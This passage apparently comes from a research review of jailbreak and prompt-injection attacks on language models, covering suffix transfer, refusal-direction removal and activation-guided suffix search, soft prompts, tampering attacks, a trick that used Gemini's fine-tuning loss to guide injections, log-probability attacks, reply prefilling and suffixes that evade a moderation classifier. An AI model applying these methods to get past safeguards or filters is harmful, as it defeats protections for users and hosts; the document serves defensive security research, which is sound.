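Later work made the 2023 result look less general. A single example of transfer can mislead, because some target models hardly resist attacks. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) includes a jailbreak that AutoDAN found on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and that also drew an unsafe reply from the much smaller OPT-125M. But Meta released OPT-125M without training it to refuse, so it might have given such a reply to the same request without the jailbreak.

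Meade and colleagues measured how often each of 13 open models gave harmful replies with and without a suffix, and reported the difference. They developed three suffixes for each combination of source models that Zou and colleagues had used. They tested the suffixes on the same 25 AdvBench requests they had used to develop them, which favoured the attacker. They used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the replies.

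Some suffixes transferred to Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat. The average gain was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and Starling-7B-beta. The developers of those three had used preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse replies, while the more vulnerable models had learned to refuse only by imitating examples. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. In a later version of the paper, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade and colleagues still concluded that transfer is poor and inconsistent.

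Part of this is a failure of the search, so it is weaker evidence about transfer than it seems. Suffixes that Meade and colleagues developed directly on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised harmful replies from that same model by only 4 points on average, which left little effect to transfer to other models. Zou and colleagues had reported that one suffix developed on Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 84% of new requests to that model, whereas Meade and colleagues found low and very uneven gains on it. The two teams scored replies differently, and Meade's team averaged over three searches, including unlucky ones. Meade and colleagues claim only that this search rarely finds suffixes that break these models, not that none exist.

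Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from either result because OpenAI may have since patched its models against such suffixes.

### Similarity as a predictor

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried to explain why jailbreaks transfer between some pairs of models and not others. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten replies to each prompt from each model. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much it helped with the harmful request.

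To measure similarity, they passed 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and read the activations from a layer about four-fifths of the way through. For every prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations. If G is the set of all such links in one model and G′ the set in another, the similarity is

m = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|,

the share of links that the two models have in common. Two identical models score 1.

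They then measured how well a prompt's average score on the source predicts its success on the target. Their measure is the probability that a prompt that worked on the target had a higher score on the source than one that failed, so guessing gives 0.5. This probability was high for every pair of very similar models. It was also high for some dissimilar pairs, so similarity seems sufficient for good prediction but not necessary. Similarity and this probability were more closely correlated among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

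Angell and colleagues also ran an experiment much like the one Zou and colleagues had proposed, with open models as the targets. They trained a model from one family to imitate a model from another, using the target's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions but none to harmful ones. When Qwen2.5-14B imitated Gemma-2-27B, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. After this training, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator worked better on the target in all three pairs they tried, as did suffixes they had developed using the imitator's gradients.

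This makes the Vicuna explanation more plausible, and it shows that text access can partly substitute for gradients on the target. It is weaker evidence that similarity itself causes transfer, because imitation changes many things about a model at once. Angell and colleagues also note that the rise in transfer did not closely follow the rise in similarity during training.

If the trend continued up to a similarity of 1, attacks should carry over very well between copies with the same weights. This can't be assumed for near copies, because Schaeffer and colleagues' images failed completely on their two-stage model, which began with the same components as the source model. The kind of attack may account for some of the difference. Angell and colleagues' main result concerns a fixed set of jailbreak strategies that nobody had fitted to the source model, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues fitted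 their images to it as closely as gradients allowed. The *HarmLevelBench* result is consistent with this, since hand-written jailbreaks survived compression better than automated ones.

### What open models leave out

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers sent the attacks straight to the model, so the results do not show how many a host's filters would stop. Angell and colleagues argue for external classifiers because an attacker can get around safeguards inside the weights by imitating the model.

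A downloaded model also has no account monitoring to limit the number of attempts. Success rates from trying many candidate attacks on open models are therefore upper limits for an attacker whose account is monitored, unless the attacker can learn from failed attempts.

Most of the targets were also small by current standards. Tan and colleagues' models had 7 to 13 billion parameters, as did most of Meade and colleagues'. The gap between models that learned refusals from examples and models trained with preference optimisation suggests that the kind of safety training can matter more than size. Hosts rarely publish enough about their safety training to show which open model's training it resembles.

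## Experiments that turn findings about activations into prompts

An edit to a model's activations matters for the production deployment only if it helps someone find text with a similar effect. In small open models, it often does. Researchers who know how a model represents refusal internally can search for text that suppresses it. On some models, this works far more often than an ordinary suffix search. It is less clear whether such searches find anything that a good search without activations would miss.

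### The refusal direction

At one layer and one position in the text, a model's activations mark a point in a space that often has several thousand dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found that refusal in each depended largely on one direction in this space. They ran each model on harmful and harmless requests and averaged the activations for each group. If μ is the harmful average and ν the harmless one, removing the direction means replacing each activation x with

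x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx), where r̂ = (μ − ν) / ‖μ − ν‖.

Here r̂ is the unit vector pointing from the harmless average to the harmful average, and r̂ᵀx is how far x extends along it. Suppose a toy model has only two numbers per activation, with a harmful average of (3, 1) and a harmless average of (1, 1). Then r̂ is (1, 0), and removing the part of (2.5, 4) that lies along r̂ leaves (0, 4).

Each layer and position gives a slightly different direction. Arditi and colleagues chose the one that best switched refusal on and off with little other effect. When they removed it throughout each model, the models complied with many harmful requests. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to answer a question about the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

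The system prompt could still greatly affect compliance after this edit. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B complied 79.9% of the time without its default system prompt and 22.6% with it. The prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B.

Arditi and colleagues also tested how a suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B affects this direction by adding it to 128 harmful requests. The activations then pointed along the refusal direction about as weakly as they do for harmless requests, whereas with random suffixes of the same length they still pointed strongly along it. With the successful suffix, the eight attention heads (components that carry information between positions) that contributed most to the refusal direction attended mainly to the suffix instead of the request.

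That evidence came from one suffix on one model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes* (2025) offers broader support. It reports that suffixes that push activations more strongly away from the refusal direction also tend to transfer better.

In some models, a single direction does not fully account for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them had much the same effect. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), removing one direction was enough for the smaller Qwen3 models, but the 8-billion-parameter version complied with more than half of harmful requests only when at least three were removed. Searching for text that suppresses one direction may therefore work less well on larger models.

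### Searches guided by activations

In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) modified two existing search methods, greedy coordinate gradient search and AutoDAN. Their search favoured text that made a compliant reply more likely and kept the model's activations from pointing along the refusal direction. They generated the compliant reply with the same model after removing its refusal direction, which gave slightly stronger suffixes than using a stock opening.

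Greedy coordinate gradient search alone succeeded on 2% of 50 AdvBench requests on Llama-3 8B, the source model, and adding the refusal term raised this to 58%. Transfer to other open models also improved, from 12% to 82% on Vicuna and from 8% to 90% on one version of Mistral, but only from 0% to 8% on Llama 2.

For a second test, they made 50 suffixes on Llama-3 8B, kept the one that worked best across the original requests, and tried it on 50 new requests. The table shows the percentage of those new requests on which it worked.

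| Target | Gradient search | Gradient search with refusal term | AutoDAN | AutoDAN with refusal term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20 | 86 | 72 | 90 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 30 | 14 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 22 | 56 | 76 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 22 | 60 | 86 |
| Llama-3-RR | not given | 74 | 34 | 46 |
| Mistral-RR | not given | 90 | 70 | 56 |

With 50 requests, a difference of 10 points could easily be chance, but most of the gains are larger. Choosing the best of many suffixes also helps without any knowledge of activations, and raised the success of plain gradient search on Llama-2 from 34% to 88%. Every method in the table uses this selection, so it can't explain the differences between the columns.

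None of these targets was the deployed version of Llama-3 8B. The nearest was Llama-3-RR, a descendant trained with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the activations leading to harmful output. On HarmBench, one suffix from the parent worked on 25% of requests to Llama-3-RR, and for 65% of requests, at least one of the 50 suffixes did. The defence's developers had reported a success rate of only 2.5% for suffixes found by searching directly on the hardened model. A host that hardens its production model but lets researchers study the unhardened parent therefore can't assume that the hardening will stop the attacks they find. When Huang and colleagues tried their prompts on OpenAI's o1, a production safeguard, apparently an input filter, rejected some of them before they reached the model.

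Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. Their probes told harmful requests from harmless ones, and the search looked for a suffix that made a harmful request register as harmless. They compared this with nanoGCG, a version of greedy coordinate gradient search, and with the requests alone:

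| Source model | Request alone | nanoGCG | Probe-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12% | 85% | 91% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 53% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 6% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The probes helped most where the ordinary search failed. A version that used the refusal direction instead of probes succeeded 95% of the time on Qwen but only 40% to 54% of the time on the other three models. Another version, which tried to disrupt particular attention heads, succeeded 94% of the time on Qwen. But targeting randomly chosen heads in the last layers worked about as well, so knowing which heads mattered did not help.

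Winninger and colleagues measured these rates on the source models, running on a single graphics processor, so the rates don't show whether the attacks work on a production deployment. They may also be too high. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) tried to reproduce the results of the refusal-direction version and got substantially lower success rates with a different judge, a gap Akar attributes to the choice of judge. The comparison with nanoGCG is less affected by this problem if the original judge was equally lenient to both methods.

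Reading activations can also make a search faster without making it much more successful. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) describes a version of AutoDAN that used probes to choose between candidate prompts. It matched or beat ordinary AutoDAN on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. With probes on early layers, which can score a prompt before the model has finished processing it, the search took about half the time.

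Most of the source models in these experiments were small. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) also searched for suffixes that suppress the refusal direction. The smaller models they tested were vulnerable and the larger ones resisted, but computing power limited the search, and a longer one might have done better.

A host also needs to know what attackers can do without access to activations. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) compares an editing attack with two text attacks on HarmBench. The editing attack removed two to seven refusal directions, using the number that worked best on each model. The text attacks were greedy coordinate gradient search and Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion's adaptive attack, which uses log-probabilities.

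| Model | Removing several directions | Gradient search | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 59.1% | 32.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | 88.1% | 1.9% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96.0% | 38.4% | 94.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.3% | 5.0% | 93.7% |

The adaptive attack did about as well as the edit on all four models, so text can reach the same behaviour even on Llama-3 and Gemma 2, where gradient search did badly. The comparison isn't quite even, because the adaptive attack can be tailored to each request while the edit is the same for all of them. But it suggests that the edit's large gains over gradient search overstate how much access to activations would help an attacker who already has log-probabilities. On a model hardened with circuit breakers, the edit worked on 25.8% of requests and the text attacks failed.

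### Internal states that no prompt produces

Steering can put a model into a state that no text produces. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved this under assumptions that they argue fit real models. A model's vocabulary and maximum input length are finite, so it has a finite number of possible prompts. Each prompt produces particular points in activation space, with gaps between them. Adding a steering vector almost always moves an activation into a gap. If someone chooses a vector that makes the activations at one token exactly match another prompt's, the activations almost surely differ again at the next token.

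Mishra and colleagues conclude that successfully steering a model isn't, by itself, evidence that prompts can do the same. That seems right, but their proof rules out only prompts that produce exactly the same activations as steering, and an attacker doesn't need an exact match. The proof extends an earlier result that any two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. But models give the same answer to many differently worded questions, so different activations can lead to the same behaviour.

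Mishra and colleagues also looked for prompts that would reproduce steered activations. They tried converting the activations to the nearest tokens and, separately, putting many examples of the wanted behaviour before a request. Neither method reproduced the activations, but they weren't designed to search for the closest match. Akar ran such a search, computing the activations that a steering vector would produce and then looking for a suffix whose activations came close to them.

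For a vector that makes a model answer in German, the suffix reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly and transferred well to other prompts and models. For a vector that suppresses refusal, the suffixes usually produced replies without stock refusal phrases, but a stricter judge found that only some of those replies helped with the harmful request. This difference isn't surprising, because a text that produces German was bound to exist (anyone can simply ask for it), while developers train models to refuse harmful requests however they are worded.

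A suffix that works may affect the model's activations differently from the edit that inspired it. Winninger and colleagues compared the two on 60 harmful requests to Llama 3.2 1B. Both weakened the refusal direction, but after each edit the activations moved back towards refusal and never resembled those of ordinary text. With the suffix, the refusal direction stayed weak through the rest of the model, and the activations in later layers looked much like those produced by random suffixes.

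Producing the intended activations doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour either. In another test on the same model, suffixes that made one middle layer classify a request as harmless never produced a jailbreak, because later layers classified it as harmful again.

### Soft prompts and conversion to text

A soft prompt is a list of embeddings that don't have to match any tokens, so an attacker can adjust it by tiny amounts. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) found that soft prompt attacks overcame the safety training of open models more efficiently than text attacks or fine-tuning.

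The simplest way to convert a soft prompt to text is to replace each embedding with the token whose embedding is nearest, but this can remove the attack completely. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) describes an attack that slightly alters the embeddings of the harmful request itself. The changes are so small that every embedding remains closest to its original token, so conversion returns the original request without the jailbreak.

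Larger changes may not survive conversion to tokens either. The attack in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) uses an embedding that keeps a model reasoning until it reaches its output limit. When the embedding was converted to the nearest tokens, the attack's loss typically returned to its level before any training, because the conversion moved the embedding further than the attack could tolerate.

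Both results are for the simplest conversion, done after the search has finished. Huang's and Winninger's teams avoided conversion losses by choosing among real tokens at every step, using the activations only to judge which tokens were better. So we can infer little from these losses about the risk from someone who can read activations and searches directly for text.

In practice, soft prompts sometimes do worse than text prompts. An earlier attack on embeddings succeeded on 9.6% of HarmBench requests against Llama-3-RR, compared with 25% for Huang and colleagues' best text suffix. Every text prompt is also a list of embeddings, so an ideal search over embeddings could have found that suffix or something better. The low figure therefore reflects a poor search, and a host shouldn't treat one soft-prompt attack's success rate as an upper limit for text attacks.

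### What tampering predicts about prompts

Changing a model's weights or activations may also reveal how vulnerable the unaltered model is to prompts that nobody has found yet. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had gone through unlearning, which here was training meant to remove knowledge about dangerous biology. They used five attacks on inputs and six that tampered with embeddings, activations or weights, and measured how much of the knowledge each attack restored on a multiple-choice test.

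For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks restored at least as much knowledge as the best input attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, contributed a private input attack whose details most of the team did not know. The fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as this private attack on 60 of the 65 models. A host could therefore use fine-tuning to cautiously estimate what input attacks might achieve, though the estimate would sometimes be too low.

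The success of tampering attacks would often be far too high an estimate of the success of input attacks. The unlearning method that scored best overall, a form of the circuit-breaker training used for Llama-3-RR, cut accuracy on the biology test from 70% to 26%. The best of five input attacks raised it only to 28%. The best tampering attack raised it to 66%, which shows that the knowledge was still in the weights.

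Other kinds of tampering better predicted which models would be more vulnerable to input attacks. These included changes to embeddings and activations, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and fine-tuning on harmless text. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning also predicted the results of the institute's private attack, though less well. Che and colleagues then used the results of four attacks to predict the worst result of any other input attack. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the true values when all four were input attacks, and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks.

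Of the 65 models, 64 are checkpoints from eight training methods applied to one original model, so they provide less evidence than 65 independent models would. For jailbreaks, Che and colleagues had only nine models. Fine-tuning still tended to outperform input attacks, but they found no clear evidence that the success of the two was reliably correlated. On the jailbreak models, tampering did correlate well with Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from the testing company Haize Labs.

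An attacker who ran these tests on a research interface might learn that a model is a promising target, but would still have to find a prompt that works. Later work on tampering has mostly studied open-weight models, where the attacker can keep the altered model and doesn't need a prompt. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on defending such models, cites a large benchmark in which fine-tuning attacks were again the most effective and existing defences weakened when the attacks varied.

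## Attacks measured on commercial models through their own interfaces

Commercial hosts generally don't share gradients or activations, but some have exposed other numbers that can guide an attacker's search. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, found one such number in Google's fine-tuning service for Gemini and used it to improve prompt injections against Gemini models. They also ran a random-search control and tested the finished attacks on other Gemini versions, so their results show how much of each attack's success came from using that number.

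### Training loss as a substitute for log-probabilities

Google's ordinary developer service for Gemini did not report log-probabilities, but its fine-tuning service let developers upload pairs of inputs and wanted outputs, train a model on them and see the training loss. At each training step, the service calculated the loss before changing the weights. If the change is tiny, the model stays practically the same as the public one, so the loss shows how likely the public model is to produce the wanted output. Labunets and colleagues used the service only to obtain these losses. They requested changes so small that reducing them further did not alter the reported losses.

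Google did not document how it calculated the loss, so the team had to check that it tracked log-probabilities. Google's separate enterprise service did report the average log-probability of the model's own replies. Assuming that both services ran the same model, they compared the two numbers and found a relationship of roughly this form:

reported loss ≈ K(x) − log p(y | x).

Here x is the input, y is the wanted output, and K(x) is an unknown amount that depends only on x. Across ten open-ended questions, the correlation between loss and average log-probability approached 1 as the replies got longer.

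An attacker's search keeps y fixed and changes x, so one candidate can get a lower loss than another just because its K(x) is lower. This matters little when y is long and the log-probability term is large, but it could make the loss unreliable when y is short. The team tested short outputs with three trivia questions and made ten versions of each by adding a random token. Over 100 repetitions per question, the version with the lowest loss was usually among the best few by log-probability. The service also returned losses in a shuffled order. The team could undo most of the shuffling, and the remaining errors added a little more noise.

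### How much the signal helped

The attacks started from 40 test cases in Purple Llama, a set of security benchmarks from Meta. Each case is a hand-written prompt injection in something the user asks about, such as a web page or code. The search changed only the tokens around the planted instruction.

Labunets and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model followed the planted instruction without alerting the user. In one case, a program contains a comment with an instruction to give the program's output as 10. The attack fails if the model mentions the odd comment, although any reply containing "10" would have counted as a success under the benchmark's original scoring question.

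The control was the same search with random numbers in place of the losses. It resembles what a text-only attacker would do by trying dozens of random variants and keeping the one that works best. The table gives success rates with standard deviations.

| Model | Plain injection | Random-search control | Search guided by loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% ± 2.8 | 43.8% ± 3.5 | 65.3% ± 3.8 |
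| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% ± 2.2 | 61.3% ± 4.2 | 82.0% ± 4.2 |

The loss added about 21 points on each model, slightly more than half of the total gain over the plain injection. The team scored the attacks through ordinary text generation, not the fine-tuning service, so these rates already reflect the switch between interfaces on what should be the same model. They do not reflect any filters or monitoring that a product built on Gemini might add.

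The error bars understate the uncertainty because they only show how much the rate varied when the team scored the same attacks on the same 40 cases 20 times. They leave out any variation from using different cases or rerunning the search. If the control and the guided search had used separate sets of cases, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 10 points on each model, so a 21-point gap would be about twice its standard error. Both searches used the same cases, which probably makes the true uncertainty smaller. The loss very likely helped, but its contribution could easily be 10 points or 30.

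The way the team picked the finished attack also raises the rates. For each case, they scored the text from every round of the search and reported the best result. If 45 texts each work 20% of the time and a researcher tries each one 20 times, the highest-scoring text will typically seem to work about 40% of the time. The plain injection was a single text, so its rate was not raised this way, and some of the control's 16 to 19 point lead over it may be luck. The gap between the control and the guided search is more trustworthy because the team picked the best round in both.

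Some of the control's text was not random. In 15 of the 40 cases, the planted instruction was ambiguous, and the team started both searches with an added phrase telling the model to follow it. This clearer wording may account for some of the control's advantage over the plain injection.

Injections that tried to send the user to a fake password-reset page worked much less well than some others, succeeding only about 10% of the time on 1.5 Flash and 20% on 1.0 Pro. Labunets and colleagues suspect that Google had trained the models to resist phishing.

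### Moving the attacks to other Gemini models

The team then tried the finished attacks on other Gemini models, again alongside the control texts. One target, "gemini-1.0-pro", had no version number in its name and was probably the source model or a very similar one. In the table, "added" is the percentage-point gap between the guided search and the control.

| Target | From 1.0 Pro: control | Guided | Added | From 1.5 Flash: control | Guided | Added |
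|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro, general name | 64.5% | 87.5% | 23.0 | 69.5% | 73.0% | 3.5 |
| 1.5 Flash | 45.0% | 56.0% | 11.0 | source | source | source |
| 1.5 Pro | 53.0% | 63.5% | 10.5 | 55.5% | 60.5% | 5.0 |
| 2.0 Flash | 82.5% | 86.5% | 4.0 | 85.5% | 89.0% | 3.5 |

The raw rates overstate how well the attacks transferred. The attacks from 1.5 Flash, which Labunets and colleagues describe as strong, succeeded at least 60% of the time on every target, but the control texts from 1.5 Flash did almost as well. Most of what transferred was the planted instruction and the benefit of trying many variants, which any text-only attacker could have had.

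Under the general 1.0 Pro name, the signal contributed 23 points, compared with 21 on the source model. On later models, it contributed about half that or less. This pattern is consistent with a search that exploited quirks of one set of weights.

These gaps are also uncertain. The controls' standard deviations were between 5 and 7 points for attacks from 1.0 Pro, and the team scored each transferred attack only five times. When they repeated the test at temperature zero, the gap on 1.5 Flash fell from 11 points to 2.5, while the gap on 1.0 Pro rose from 23 to 25.5. The evidence that the signal helps on 1.0 Pro, the near copy, is therefore fairly strong, but the signal may contribute almost nothing on 1.5 Flash.

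The guided attacks did slightly better on the general 1.0 Pro name (87.5%) than on the version they were made for (82.0%). If the team picked the best round afresh on each target, the smaller number of scorings would have inflated the transferred rates more than the original ones. The control would be inflated too, which is another reason to look at the gap between the guided attacks and the control instead of the raw rate.

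The 4-point gain on 2.0 Flash is hard to interpret because the control already succeeded 82.5% of the time, so no attack could have added more than 17.5 points. One way to allow for this ceiling is to measure the share of the control's failures that the guided search turned into successes. That share was about 23% on 2.0 Flash, 20% on 1.5 Flash and 22% on 1.5 Pro, compared with 65% on 1.0 Pro, so by this measure the signal helped about equally on the three later models. The ceiling therefore explains why the gain was smaller on 2.0 Flash than on 1.5 Flash, but it doesn't explain the drop after 1.0 Pro.

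Labunets and colleagues suggest that 2.0 Flash may be better at following instructions, including planted ones. A host's newer model can therefore be easier to attack even if attacks fitted to the older one lose most of their advantage.

### Google's own tests

According to Labunets and colleagues, Google had already searched for such attacks on Gemini 1.5 using internal access, 15 million queries and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines the best candidates. The resulting texts got the model to disclose sensitive information in only 0% to 9% of cases.

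The two tests involved very different tasks. Google wanted universal attacks, in which one text works across many conversations, while Labunets and colleagues searched separately for an attack in each of their 40 cases. Google's attack had to extract private information that the attacker did not know in advance. Most of the Purple Llama cases require something simpler, such as a wrong answer or a misleading summary.

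The difference in queries is also smaller than it looks. Labunets and colleagues count 90 queries per case, but each query was a fine-tuning job that scored 1,000 candidates, for a total of 90,000 scored candidates per case and 3.6 million across all 40 cases. The fine-tuning jobs were free at the time, and the team spent under $10 on generating text, but each case took about 15 hours on 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on 1.5 Flash.

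Even so, the difficulty of universal attacks on private data can't fully explain Google's low rates, because attacks in Google's later tests had the same kind of goal and succeeded far more often. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that model family, describes attacks in which a planted email tries to make the model send a user's passport number to the attacker. Google tested each attack on 500 made-up conversations that it had not used to find the attack. The report gives success rates for newer models and the change from older models, which together imply rates of 82% to 96% for three kinds of attack on a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash.

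The scenarios and model versions may not match exactly, but a difference this large suggests that Google's first search was weak. Internal access and millions of queries do not guarantee a good attack, so a host that searches its own model and finds almost nothing has not established an upper limit on how well attacks can work.

### The repair and what it left

Labunets and colleagues reported the problem to Google on November 18, 2024, and Google changed the service in early April 2025. It set a minimum size for training steps, so a job can no longer leave the model practically unchanged. It also made the service process examples in groups, so users can no longer match a reported loss to a single input. OpenAI began enforcing a minimum step size around January 2025, while the team was testing the attack on GPT-4 models and before the team had reported anything to OpenAI.

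Labunets and colleagues had doubted that such limits would work as a general solution, because they also hurt honest developers. Small training steps often make training more stable, and developers need detailed losses to see whether it is going well. Checking the training data would not have helped much either. A check can look for known jailbreaks, but attackers can disguise the data's purpose, and the team describes its training jobs as indistinguishable from ordinary ones.

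Google's change cut off the signal, but attacks people had already found would keep working until Google retrained or replaced the model, or added a filter that caught them.

### Attacks guided by log-probabilities

Some services have reported log-probabilities directly. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, used them to attack GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model that continues a text instead of chatting. They tried to make it produce each of 574 harmful strings exactly, which is harder than getting just any harmful reply. They succeeded on 79.6% of the strings for at most 10 cents each, and on 86.0% for at most 20 cents each.

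Hayase and colleagues' starting text produced 28% of the strings without any search. When they began from random text instead, the search succeeded on only 2 of the 20 strings they tried. So the log-probabilities helped a great deal, but mainly in combination with a good starting point. When they reran the finished attacks, about 90% worked again. Some attacks would therefore fail between a research interface and production even if the model had not changed.

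Access to the target's own log-probabilities helped much more in producing exact strings than access to a similar model did. Hayase and colleagues developed attacks entirely on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model, and these never made the 7-billion-parameter one produce the exact string. When they used the larger model only to suggest candidates and chose among them with the smaller model's log-probabilities, they succeeded on 38.8% of the strings.

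Gradients added less once an attacker had log-probabilities. On the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, Hayase and colleagues' improved version of greedy coordinate gradient search needed about half as many queries as the original. Without gradients, the improved version still beat the original by about 30%. If a host already exposes full log-probabilities, gradients would therefore mainly reduce the number of queries this kind of attack needs, rather than make it newly possible.

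Hayase and colleagues also attacked OpenAI's moderation service, a safety classifier that returned a score for each category of harmful content. They used the scores to search for a suffix that would stop the service from flagging a text. After 2,000 requests, they had a suffix that worked on 99.2% of 554 strings not used in the search, though about 34% of all the strings passed without any suffix. The experiment shows that a classifier's scores can help an attacker evade it, but the suffix did not also have to make a model comply. The suffixes looked random, so a filter for improbable text would probably have caught them.

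OpenAI has restricted log-probabilities in several steps. Around September 2023, it stopped reporting them for text that users supply, which had been the direct way to measure how likely a chosen reply was. Hayase and colleagues worked around this with two other features, one that lists the most likely tokens and one that lets developers make chosen tokens more likely. In March 2024, OpenAI changed the service so that the second feature no longer affected the list.

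That same month, Carlini and colleagues published *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, which worked out a model's hidden dimension from its outputs. Restricting log-probabilities therefore hinders model theft as well as jailbreaks. After the March change, Hayase and colleagues could still have recovered the log-probabilities by a slower method, but their attack would have cost much more.

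The restrictions did not stop simpler attacks. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion needed only the log-probability of an agreeable first word in the reply. A service that returns log-probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens can reveal this if the prompt has already made that word fairly likely. They combined a hand-written prompt with a random search for a suffix that raised the log-probability, and reported success on all 50 of their harmful requests to GPT-4o.

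The same work shows that attackers often didn't need log-probabilities. The hand-written prompt alone succeeded on all 50 requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Anthropic's service didn't provide log-probabilities, but it let developers write the beginning of Claude's reply. Andriushchenko and colleagues report 100% success on every Claude model they tried, up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using either this feature or an attack transferred from another model, though they warn that the judge wrongly counted many replies from Claude 2.1 as successes. If a host removes log-probabilities but lets users begin the model's reply, attackers can still use a faster method than the one it blocked.

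### Fine-tuning the attacker's own copy

Fine-tuning services also allow a more direct attack, in which the attacker uses the fine-tuned model itself. In *Illusory Safety*, a 2025 report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro on examples of compliance with harmful requests. Each example included a jailbreak phrase, so the training strengthened a weakness that the model may already have had. The companies' checks on training data did not prevent the attack.

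Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every request, and none scored above 6% for harmfulness on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that rates how specific and convincing harmful replies are. Afterwards, every model scored above 80%. Murphy and colleagues also tried a dozen jailbreak prompts on unaltered models. Most raised the scores somewhat, but far less than fine-tuning did. Some of the strongest prompts made the replies less useful, which the benchmark did not fully capture.

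This attack doesn't need to transfer, because the attacker is the user and gets what they want from the altered copy. Labunets and colleagues' attacker wants to hijack somebody else's use of Gemini, such as an email assistant that reads a planted message. An altered copy is useless for that because the victim uses the public model. A host that offers fine-tuning therefore has to consider both risks. It can reduce the risk from altered copies by checking their outputs, since the copies run on its own servers. Murphy and colleagues say that a simple output filter would have stopped the attacks they used, though not necessarily more sophisticated ones. But a filter on the altered copy doesn't stop text that the attacker uses on the public version.

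*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), FAR.AI's full paper on the method, reports that phrases which work better as jailbreak prompts also tend to make fine-tuning attacks more severe. Someone with fine-tuning access might use this correlation to guess which prompts will work on the public model. But the correlation doesn't show what share of attacks would transfer, and the attacker could test the prompts directly on the public model.

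### What attackers achieve with text alone

Google DeepMind has tested attacks with and without log-probabilities on the same Gemini models. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. In each attack, a planted email or calendar entry tries to extract private data from earlier in the conversation. Based on work by Labunets and colleagues, they assume that a realistic attacker may have log-probabilities or a substitute for them.

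In their text-only attack, a second model writes and refines persuasive scenarios using only the target's replies. Two other attacks use log-probabilities, one to guide a model that rewrites the injection and the other to choose random tokens to add to it. The table shows success rates for extracting passport numbers. The figures for 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash are from Shi and colleagues, and those for 2.0 Flash-Lite and 2.5 Pro are from *Gemini 2.5*.

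| Model and route | Text only | Log-probabilities, rewriting | Log-probabilities, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 Flash, email | 99.8% | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| 2.0 Flash, calendar | 100% | 96.8% | 98.6% |
| 2.5 Flash, email | 53.6% | 40.8% | 4.2% |
| 2.5 Flash, calendar | 94.6% | 59.6% | 0% |
| 2.0 Flash-Lite, email | 64.8% | 52.0% | 75.4% |
| 2.5 Pro, email | 30.8% | 61.4% | 63.8% |

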